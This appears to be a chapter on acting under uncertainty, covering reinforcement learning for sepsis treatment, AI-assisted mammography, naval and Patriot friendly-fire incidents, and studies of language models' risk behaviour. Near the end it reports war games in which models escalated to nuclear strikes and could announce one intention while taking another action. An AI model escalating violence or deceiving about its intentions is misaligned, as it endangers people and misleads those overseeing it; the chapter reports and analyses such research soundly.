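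One of the 25 combinations gives neither drug nor fluid, and the program valued it in the same way as the other 24.

Komorowski and colleagues then tested the program on the records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. They estimated that its choices were worth 84.5 on the ±100 scale, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' choices. The program would have given less fluid than the doctors did and used vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses similar to the program's.

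These results don't show that the program would have saved lives. The patients whose doses matched may have been easier to treat. The estimate of 84.5 also gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the program would have, and there may be few of them. A 72-hour record contains 18 decisions. If doctors matched the program on 80% of decisions, independently each time, they would match it throughout for only 1.8% of patients. At 50%, they would do so for one patient in 262,000. Komorowski and colleagues reduced this problem by testing a policy that departed from the program's recommendations 1% of the time, but a few patients can still dominate such an estimate.

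Later work has the same difficulty. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses the OVISS study (2025), which used reinforcement learning to decide when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. Using the records of more than 14,000 patients, OVISS projected that following the model would reduce the odds of death by 19%, an odds ratio of 0.81. The guide explains how to use an "E-value" to judge whether a factor missing from the records could account for such a result. For a common outcome, an odds ratio of 0.81 gives an E-value of 1.46, which means a hidden factor could explain away the benefit if it made both the treatment and the outcome about 1.46 times as likely. How ill a patient looked to the doctor at the bedside could plausibly have that large an effect.

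### Why rare treatments look too good

A learner that relies on averages can overrate a treatment because its few recorded patients were lucky. If ten rare treatments for the same state of health each have five recorded patients and a true survival rate of 80%, there is a 98% chance that at least one has no recorded deaths.

The error also spreads to earlier decisions. The learner calculates this state's value as if every patient who reaches it will get the "perfect" treatment next, so it overrates decisions that tend to bring patients there. Komorowski and colleagues partly guarded against this in the AI Clinician by excluding transitions seen fewer than five times, but the example shows that five is a low threshold.

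Judging each treatment by a pessimistic estimate corrects the error. If all five patients given a treatment survive, its true survival rate could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% limit. For a familiar treatment with 400 survivors out of 500, the limit is 77%, so a pessimistic learner recommends the familiar one. Larger systems often use conservative Q-learning, which "underestimates rarely observed treatments", according to *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to steroid doses and checked the result on a second database, though again only on past records.

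This caution harms patients when the rare treatment is better. Even if the treatment saved everyone, it would need 12 recorded survivors before its lower limit passed 77%. Doctors who keep choosing the familiar treatment will never produce those records, and a system that recommends it gives them another reason to keep choosing it.

### Treatments to avoid

Fatemi and colleagues object to keeping a learner close to recorded practice, because that practice may have been poor. They instead use the data to identify dangerous treatments, which is easier than identifying the best one. Enough bad outcomes can show that a treatment is dangerous, but showing that it is the best requires knowing how all the alternatives would have turned out.

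They define a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. Their system trains one network with a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else. If Q_D(s, a) is the resulting value of treatment a in state s, then −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest possible chance of death after that treatment, assuming the best care from then on. A second network, trained with +1 for each recovery, serves as a check. The safety rule for a policy is

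chance of choosing a in state s ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a).

If a treatment carries at least an 80% chance of death, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This narrows the options, sometimes too far. If only two treatments are possible and both carry an 80% chance of death, the rule allows each at most 20% of the time, which leaves no permitted choice for the remaining 60%. In a true dead-end, the rule forbids every option, including giving no drugs, even though the doctor must choose one.

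Fatemi and colleagues trained the system on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis and tested it on 2,942 other patients, 282 of whom had died. A day before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Two days before death, it classified 2.7% of these patients as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Because survivors far outnumbered those who died, even a low false-positive rate can produce a large share of false alarms. If the two-day rates applied to all the test patients, the system would flag about eight who died and five who lived.

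The highest level of alarm requires an estimated chance of death of only about 25%. Fatemi and colleagues warn that nobody should read a flag as proof of a dead-end or use it to deny a patient treatment.

It is harder to tell whether the flagged treatments caused the harm. Patients' estimated prospects dropped four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The increase may have hurt the patients, or doctors may have been responding to a decline that had already begun. The researchers left this question to future work. They also had not tested the system at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

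### What doctors do with the advice

Recent studies have tested such systems in harder conditions. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy et al., 2025) tested the AI Clinician on data from emergency departments, where clinicians make many of the pivotal decisions in sepsis care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin et al., 2026) studied the quality of a model's advice and what doctors did with it.

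Their model finds the 100 most similar cases in its records, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It chooses among twelve plans, so each plan has about eight comparable cases on average, and some death rates are probably estimated from very few. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's choices did better overall than the original doctors' choices. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, where doctors most needed help, but not in cases that were merely severe. Complex cases included those with abnormal results in many organ systems or with very different treatments that all looked reasonable.

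Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complex cases each, based on real patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. The physicians saw one of three kinds of advice, or none:

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
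| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the types of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with giving no advice, but a single recommendation did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. When the recommendation was poor, physicians often chose a similar plan, for example by accepting the fluids and changing the vasopressors. These adjusted plans were usually better than plans far from the advice. Several physicians said the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

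When the list of warnings wrongly included a good treatment, physicians became less likely to choose it (4.1%, down from 15.5%). This counts against flagging only what to avoid, although the experiment used a different model from the one for dead-ends. It also used written cases and expert ratings, so it can't show whether any patient would have lived longer.

### Deferring a diagnosis

In diagnosis, a system can give an answer when it is likely to be right and leave the other cases to a doctor. CoDoC, a deferral system from 2023, does this with the confidence score of an existing diagnostic model, as *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes. An example with invented numbers shows how deferral can beat both the model and the doctor:

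| Model's score | Scans | Model's errors | Doctor's errors | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly healthy | 8,000 | 16 | 80 | Model |
| Unclear | 1,500 | 450 | 150 | Doctor |
| Clearly diseased | 500 | 25 | 40 | Model |

The model alone makes 491 errors and the doctor alone makes 270. Together they make 191, with the doctor reading only 15% of the scans. The gain depends on the doctor being more accurate than the model on the scans where the model is unsure. If doctors found those scans just as hard, deferring them would add work without reducing errors. Deferral can't catch a scan that the model misreads with high confidence. A designer would also have to count missed disease and false alarms separately before choosing the boundaries for deferral.

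*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced liver scarring, while the model was better at recognising early scarring. Combining the two cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92% in its tests.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence about sharing diagnostic work between AI and radiologists comes from breast screening. A missed cancer grows until someone finds it, while a false alarm causes anxiety and sometimes an unnecessary invasive procedure, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to standard screening or to screening in which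 an AI model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results, and Sánchez adds the detection figures from an earlier analysis:

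| Outcome | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those found between screenings or within two years of the last one. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and 2.2% of women with AI-supported screening had to return for further tests, compared with 2.0% in the other group.

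Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI support in breast cancer screening did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. They narrowly met that goal, since their data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that the 12% reduction was not statistically significant.

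The increase in sensitivity was significant, but sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, so it also rises with overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Even if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other extra cancers might have become dangerous later, and the European panel takes their type as a sign of real benefit, since most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. But Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis.

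MASAI also tested triage by risk rather than uncertainty. A score of 10 means that the model rates cancer as likely, possibly with high confidence. A mammogram unlike anything in the training data could score 5 and go to a single reader. The trial therefore supports giving more attention to women with the highest risk scores, but it does not show that the model can detect when its own score is unreliable.

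The meaning of a score can also change between software versions. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, MASAI used version 1.7 of the Transpara software. The study compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 of a model approved in the US and Europe that uses the same kind of ten-point score. The newer version gave 93.5% of the cancers found by screening a score of 10, up from 87.1% with the older one. For interval cancers, the figure stayed at about 45%. With either version, MASAI's rule would have sent more than half of these interval cancers to a single reader.

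### The doctor as fallback

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, so no woman depended on the model alone. This protection works only if doctors can still notice the model's mistakes. In the smaller and less rigorous studies that Sánchez reviews, readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Wrong advice misled even physicians with training in AI.

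Regular use of AI may also weaken doctors' own skill. In one randomised trial, AI that pointed out suspicious tissue during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But in a separate before-and-after study, doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. Something else may have changed between the two periods, so this is weak evidence of lost skill. If the effect is real, a hospital that relies on doctors to take over when the software fails has a worse fallback than before.

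Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is right, so human review doesn't guarantee that the two together will do as well as the better one alone. In a randomised trial with written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

Regulators have not always required AI systems to indicate when they might be wrong, either. Sánchez describes a trial of an autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in 900 people with diabetes. Without a specialist checking the images on the spot, the test detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met targets the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set in advance. Those targets covered accuracy across a group of patients and did not require the test to flag individual results that might be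 wrong.

### Further tests and adaptive trials

A doctor who is unsure can order another test, which is worthwhile if the result could change the treatment and the patient can wait for it. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a trial that used AI to decide whom to offer another test. The trial invited women whose mammograms looked normal to radiologists but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned participants to have an MRI scan or not. A scan could reveal cancer in an individual woman. Researchers also compare the number of advanced cancers in the two groups over 27 months to test whether such scans prevent them.

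Randomised trials can also supply the evidence that a pessimistic learner lacks. If doctors rarely choose a treatment, a trial can assign it to enough patients to measure its effect, and random assignment keeps it from going mainly to the sickest. Some patients in the trial get the worse treatment, but an adaptive trial reduces their number by changing the assignments as results come in.

In a hypothetical trial, 400 patients each receive one of two treatments, A and B, which save 70% and 80% of patients. If each treatment goes to 200 patients, 100 patients will die on average. An adaptive trial might start with 100 patients on each and then give whichever treatment is ahead to three-quarters of the remaining 200. If B is ahead, an average of 95 patients will die. But there is about a 4% chance that A will be ahead by luck, which would raise the average to 105. Shifting assignments more aggressively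 would save more patients when the early results are right and lose more when they are wrong. It would also leave fewer patients on one treatment, making the comparison less precise.

Patients have to agree to this kind of exploration, because much of what researchers learn from it will benefit other people. Many sepsis patients are too ill to consent, and the decision can't wait until they recover. Researchers then need either a relative's agreement or an ethics committee's permission to start treatment and ask for the patient's consent later.

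A trial also needs rules set in advance for when to stop. If one treatment is clearly harming people, the investigators should not keep assigning it just to get a more exact estimate. But checking the results repeatedly makes a false conclusion more likely. If two treatments are equally good and the investigators test for a difference five times at the usual 5% level, they have about a 14% chance of finding one at least once. One common rule keeps the overall chance at 5% by testing at about the 1.6% level each time. Even then, a trial that stops early for benefit tends to overstate how good the treatment is, because a chance run of good results makes stopping more likely.

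## Military systems: wrongful attack and failure to respond

Unlike doctors diagnosing sepsis, a warship's crew may have to judge whether an approaching aircraft is dangerous while an enemy tries to mislead them. They can attack an aircraft that poses no threat or fail to respond to one that does. The US Navy made both mistakes in the Persian Gulf within fourteen months during the Iran-Iraq War.

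### The Stark and the Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, and the ship never fired a weapon or used a countermeasure. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight to Dubai. The details below come from the formal investigation of the Stark attack, which the US Navy (2018) released with its opinions blacked out, and from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

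| | Stark | Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching aircraft | Iraqi fighter with two missiles | Iranian airliner |
| What the crew believed | It would pass by harmlessly | It was an F-14 fighter descending to attack |
| What the sensors showed | It had turned towards the ship | It was climbing |
| Time available | Under five minutes from the turn to the first hit | About seven minutes from detection to firing |
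| Deaths | 37 sailors | About 290 people on the airliner |

Briefers had told the Stark's officers that a deliberate attack on a US warship was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger. The officers had orders to take graduated steps against a possible threat and not to wait for a first attack before defending the ship. Yet the officer in charge of the ship's defence gave little weight to the possibility of an attack, and his team prepared to collect data on the jet for a routine report. When the jet was 43 nautical miles away, an operator asked permission to send a standard radio warning, and the officer told him to wait. Two minutes later the jet turned towards the ship, and nobody noticed. The crew sent their first warning after the jet had launched its first missile.

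The ship's Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that can automatically track and shoot at incoming missiles, stayed on standby throughout the attack. According to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said the crew normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic mode it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft. That precaution against wrongful attack made the ship's defence depend on someone being ready to fire the gun. The technician who operated it had left the room about 20 minutes before the missiles hit, and the main weapons console was also vacant.

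Brindel and the Navy disagreed about the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who led the investigation, concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship "if properly employed". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel wrote a letter admitting deficiencies in the watch but mainly blaming the ship's radars and electronics. An automatic tracking system was out of order, and the Phalanx gun had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, but those faults do not explain why nobody took the gun off standby. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes the Navy's inquiry as more authoritative than a House of Representatives committee's investigation, because the Navy cross-examined everyone involved while the committee interviewed only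 enlisted sailors.

The Stark's crew froze, more because they misjudged the threat than because they disliked uncertainty. Instead of either shooting or doing nothing, they could have sent a warning, called the captain, staffed the empty consoles and turned the ship to give its weapons a clear view, none of which would have hurt the pilot of a harmless jet.

After the attack, the US revised its rules of engagement for the Gulf and emphasised that captains did not have to be shot at before responding. The Vincennes was operating under those rules when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran also used for fighters. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. A crew member then picked up an identification signal that the ship associated with Iranian F-14s. The signal may have come from another aircraft near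 the airport, because the equipment did not track the airliner automatically and an operator had to adjust the range by hand.

From then on, the air-defence team treated the airliner as an F-14. One sailor repeatedly reported that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main adviser on air defence passed the reports on without checking the display in front of him. A medical team suggested that the sailor's error was a case of "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit.

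The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner accurately. But Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and its large screens did not show altitude in real time, so the captain relied on what his crew told him. Two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably did not settle the decision, given the other uncertainties and how little time was left. He also argued that the F-14 identification had made little difference, because a captain had to treat any possibly hostile aircraft the same way.

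### The Patriot losses of 2003

On the Vincennes, people misreported accurate data, but in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, software misclassified friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes three friendly-fire incidents involving the Patriot, a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In two of them, Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the other as a ballistic missile. In the third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

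One of the aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado while following its self-defence rules, and that the failure of the aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had contributed. The board of inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, because they covered many missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado coming in to land met these criteria.

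FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means that it was working without its normal links to other units, not that the software fired on its own. The software supplied the wrong classification, and the operators acted on it.

The Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the Patriot, a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight clear successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same period, and Patriots attacked two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. But those two made up 18% of the eleven targets in these figures. Because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, a very low error rate per flight still produced a large share of wrong attacks. For the same reason, a detector of unfamiliar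 inputs produces mostly false alarms when such inputs are rare.

The panel recommended giving operators more control. This is not always enough, since the operators on the Vincennes had control and a correct display but did not check the display. The panel also called for better friend-or-foe equipment and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would provide better information about potential targets.

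### The legal rule of doubt

Under Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Article 57 requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target. It also requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

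Article 50 has much the same effect as applying maxmin to the person who might be attacked. Suppose an analyst can only put the chance that someone is a fighter between 40% and 90%. A planner with a single prior might settle on 65%, but under Article 50 the planner must presume that the person is a civilian.

The article does not say how much doubt is enough. When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The US has not ratified the Protocol, but the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* requires commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

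Crowe's reasoning about the Vincennes was also ambiguity-averse, but he focused on the worst case for the ship, whereas Article 50 guards against the worst case for the possible civilian. Whether caution favours firing therefore depends on whose losses count and how large they are.

As a rough illustration using the death tolls from the two naval cases, suppose holding fire against a real attacker results in 37 deaths, firing on an airliner results in 290, and every life counts equally. Firing then saves lives on average only if the chance of an attack is above 290/327, or 89%. If an attack could kill 350 sailors, the threshold falls to 45%. A maxmin captain who can't rule out either an attacker or an airliner would hold fire if 37 sailors were at risk and fire if 350 were, regardless of how likely an attack seemed.

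US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The January 2023 version, which replaced one from 2012, requires such weapons to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

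Ending the engagement is usually a safe fallback for a drone looking for tanks, because the drone can fly home, but not for a gun that is a ship's last defence against an approaching missile. The directive partly allows for this. It requires senior officials to conduct a special review of most autonomous weapons, but exempts operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, as long as the systems do not target people.

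### Why commanders accept uncertainty

Defence against fast missiles offers the strongest case for acting on incomplete evidence. A missile that flies just above the sea at 300 metres per second and first appears on radar 25 km away will arrive in 83 seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt to shoot it down takes 20 seconds and succeeds 70% of the time:

| Procedure | Attempts possible | Chance that the missile gets through |
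|---|---|---|
| Fire as soon as the system classifies it | 4 | 0.8% |
| Wait 30 seconds for a person to confirm | 2 | 9% |

Confirmation makes a hit about eleven times as likely. The delay adds risk even when the person always gives the right answer, but it might still be worthwhile if confirmation prevents enough attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft.

A crew can reduce this conflict by using automatic fire only when the threat is high, but they then have to recognise a high threat in time and agree on it. On the night of the attack, the Stark's captain believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than the officers on watch did.

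Lost communications present a similar problem. An enemy with a jammer can easily disable a weapon that stops whenever it loses contact with its operator. According to the Defense Science Board, a Patriot battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone", so commanders can't assume someone with a better view will always be available to confirm a target. But isolation also makes mistakes more likely, and it left the battery that shot down the Tornado with less information about friendly aircraft.

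Military commanders have long accepted that waiting for certainty can lose a battle. *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a training card for British defence teams, refers to the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who described war as full of chance and small failures that upset any plan. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the American admiral Chester Nimitz told his commanders to follow "the principle of calculated risk", which meant exposing their ships to a superior force only if they had a good prospect of doing more damage than they suffered.

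Nimitz's instruction permitted a gamble only when the expected gain justified it, so it was closer to risk-neutral than risk-seeking. It also required commanders to estimate the likely damage to both sides, which a system can't do reliably if it can't tell an airliner from a fighter.

### Speed and correction

Acting fast reduces the chance of correcting a mistake. On the Vincennes, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first false report of a descent and the decision to fire. The adviser needed only a glance at his display to discover the error. A system that fires a second after classifying a target doesn't leave time for even a glance. If many units use the same software, they may all make the same mistake before anyone notices it.

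More time is useful only if someone uses it to learn something. The Vincennes' captain had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away, and he had permission to do so. He waited because the ship had not detected the radar emissions he would expect from an attacking fighter. But he was mostly occupied with the gunboats during the extra minutes, and his team did not re-examine its belief that the aircraft was an F-14.

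Warnings are a way to seek information before shooting, but silence in response can be hard to interpret. The airliner's crew did not answer the Vincennes' repeated calls. An attacker would probably have stayed silent, but so would a crew who were not listening to the emergency frequency or did not realise that the calls were meant for them.

Warnings can also cause harm. In June 1988, the USS Halyburton challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight obeyed the ship's instruction to turn and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft. Even so, a warning is usually much less dangerous than a missile, and a crew can still change its mind after giving one.

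### Doubt as a weapon

An enemy can create uncertainty on purpose. Crowe argued that neither the airliner's civilian signal nor its position in an air corridor could clear it of suspicion, because an attacker might use both as camouflage.

Suppose 1% of the aircraft approaching a ship are attackers, and 95% of airliners transmit a civilian code. The value of the code depends on how often attackers fake it:

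| Attackers that fake the code | Chance of attack if the ship receives the code | Chance of attack if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% |

In the last row, the crew learns nothing from the code. If they hold fire whenever they receive it, an attacker can get close by faking it. If they ignore it, they put real airliners in more danger. This is one reason international law prohibits combatants from pretending to be civilians in order to attack.

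The enemy doesn't have to imitate a civilian perfectly if the defending system switches to a fallback when it is uncertain. *Measuring Robustness*, another of the British training cards, recommends that a system be able to switch to a safe mode or refer the problem to a human operator when it receives unexpected inputs. These responses are sensible for an accidental fault, but an adversary who knows about them can try to trigger them. If operators can check four uncertain targets a minute and an attacker launches 40 cheap decoys, the last decoy will wait ten minutes for a decision, and a real missile that arrives behind them will wait longer. The same kind of queue formed by accident when Waymo's cars requested confirmation during the San Francisco power cut.

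If a bold system fires at anything that resembles a missile, an enemy can send decoys to use up its ammunition, or false signals that make it attack its own side. A system that is always bold or always cautious is therefore not robust against an enemy who knows which it is.

Game theorists often recommend random choices against an opponent who can predict a fixed rule. A defender could check possible decoys in a random order, so that an attacker could not count on a real missile being checked last. But it would be unacceptable to shoot at a random fraction of apparent airliners to discourage attackers from imitating them. It is better to combine evidence that is hard to fake together, such as an aircraft's flight path, its radar emissions and its known schedule. *Measuring Robustness* also advises developers to test systems against spoofing and conflicting signals. Those tests should check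 both whether the safe mode works and how easily an attacker can force the system into it.

### Language models in war games

Researchers have also used war games to study how language models behave in a crisis. In an early study from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight fictional countries over 14 days. Copies of the same model ran all eight, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike, while another model described the consequences. Each game began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

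Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a base version of GPT-4 without safety training. All five escalated in some games, often through arms races, and nuclear strikes occurred in rare cases. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average score on the researchers' escalation scale rose from about 10 to 26. The base version was the most unpredictable, which suggests that training after the base stage affects this behaviour. These models are now several generations old.

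In a study published in February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model could announce one intention and choose a different action, from surrender up to full nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none surrendered or made a lasting concession, even when losing.

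GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory of limited budgets predicts a similar change in a reward-maximising agent that is close to ruin and running out of time. Payne did not directly test whether this theory explains GPT-5.2's behaviour.

Escalation in a simulation does not by itself show a taste for risk, because it also depends on what the player expects to happen otherwise. Suppose a leader can strike, with an even chance of losing 0 or 100, or hold back and lose a certain amount:

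| Certain loss from holding back | Average loss from striking | Risk-neutral choice |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | Strike |
| 40 | 50 | Hold back |

A leader who strikes in the first row may be risk-neutral, but one who strikes in the second is risk-seeking. An observer of the strike can't tell the two leaders apart without knowing what each expected to happen if they held back.

Extreme caution can also lead to escalation. Suppose the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 100, because the enemy might strike first, and the worst outcome of striking first is a loss of 90. A maxmin leader, who compares only worst cases, will strike even if the enemy is very unlikely to attack. The Vincennes' captain faced a similar choice when he fired to protect his ship from a possible attack.

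The design of the games can add to the escalation. If copies of one model play every country, they may respond to each other in ways that a mixture of models or people would not. A model may also imitate crises from the fiction and history it was trained on, where leaders who wait are written about less often. In Payne's simulation, random accidents sometimes made an action more escalatory than the model had chosen, so some of the violence was not deliberate.

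To test whether a model seeks risk, researchers would need to fix the odds and possible losses of a strike in a scenario and tell the model what they are. They could then vary the certain loss from holding back until the model changed its choice. The loss at which it switched would be its certainty equivalent for the strike, at least in that scenario.

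## What today's language models do under uncertainty

Simple lotteries let researchers fix the odds and payoffs that a war game leaves unspecified. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a November 2026 preprint from Rethink Priorities, uses them to profile nine recent models and compares several of these with their predecessors.

### Finding a certainty equivalent

In the basic test, a model chooses between a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing, with equal probability, and a sure number of tokens. The tokens are points with no stated use. The researchers vary the sure amount from 5 to 15 and ask about each amount 50 times. They then fit a curve to the share of sure choices:

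P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x))),

where x is the sure amount. The certainty equivalent is the x at which the model picks each option half the time, which is −b₀/b₁. If a model usually gambles against 7 tokens, usually takes a sure 9 and is split at 8, its certainty equivalent is 8. The gamble averages 10, so the model pays a risk premium of 2 tokens, or 20%.

A model that chooses purely by expected value scores 9.5 or 10.5 on this test. It gambles when the sure option is 9 tokens and takes the sure option when it is 11, but at 10 the two have equal expected value. The curve crosses the halfway point between 9 and 10 if the model takes the sure option in a tie, and between 10 and 11 if it gambles. A score half a token away from 10 is therefore not evidence that a model seeks or avoids risk.

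To compare gambles over dollars, years of life or megawatt-hours, the researchers convert each certainty equivalent into a position between the worst payoff L and the best payoff H:

u = (CE − L) / (H − L).

A score of 0.5 is risk-neutral, and a lower score is risk-averse. Every prompt in the study states that the gamble has even odds, so the scores measure attitudes to risk rather than ambiguity.

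### Who chooses by expected value

The table shows certainty equivalents for a bare gamble on $0 or $400 (converted from the normalised scores) and for the token gamble, in which the prompt specifies who will receive the tokens.

| Model | $0 or $400 | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expected value* | *$200* | *10* | *10* | *10* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $190 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
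| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $190 | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $185 | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $172 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $165 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | $137 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $123 | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | $65 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | No valid result | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer for every recipient, although the prompt asked it to estimate what the recipient would prefer and most people are risk-averse. Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was a person. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 gave up about a fifth of the expected value on a person's behalf. Whether they should do this depends on whose attitude to risk should count.

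The researchers then gave the tokens one of three uses: more tokens would bring the model extra computing power, steer its future responses more strongly towards helpful behaviour, or earn a person $10 per token. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those changes were towards caution. Opus 5's certainty equivalent for its own tokens fell by 0.51 when they bought computing power and by 1.06 when they determined how strongly it was steered, while GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change.

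How the models rank in caution depends on the gamble they face. The preprint presents Opus 5 as the cautious exception among leading models, but three others were more cautious about the bare dollar gamble. GLM-5.2 was the most cautious about that gamble, yet it was neutral when the stakes were tokens for itself, while Opus 5 was slightly averse.

No model was clearly risk-seeking in any of the 21 situations used to build its profile. Llama 4's score of 10.44 is about what a risk-neutral model would get if it chose the gamble when the options were tied.

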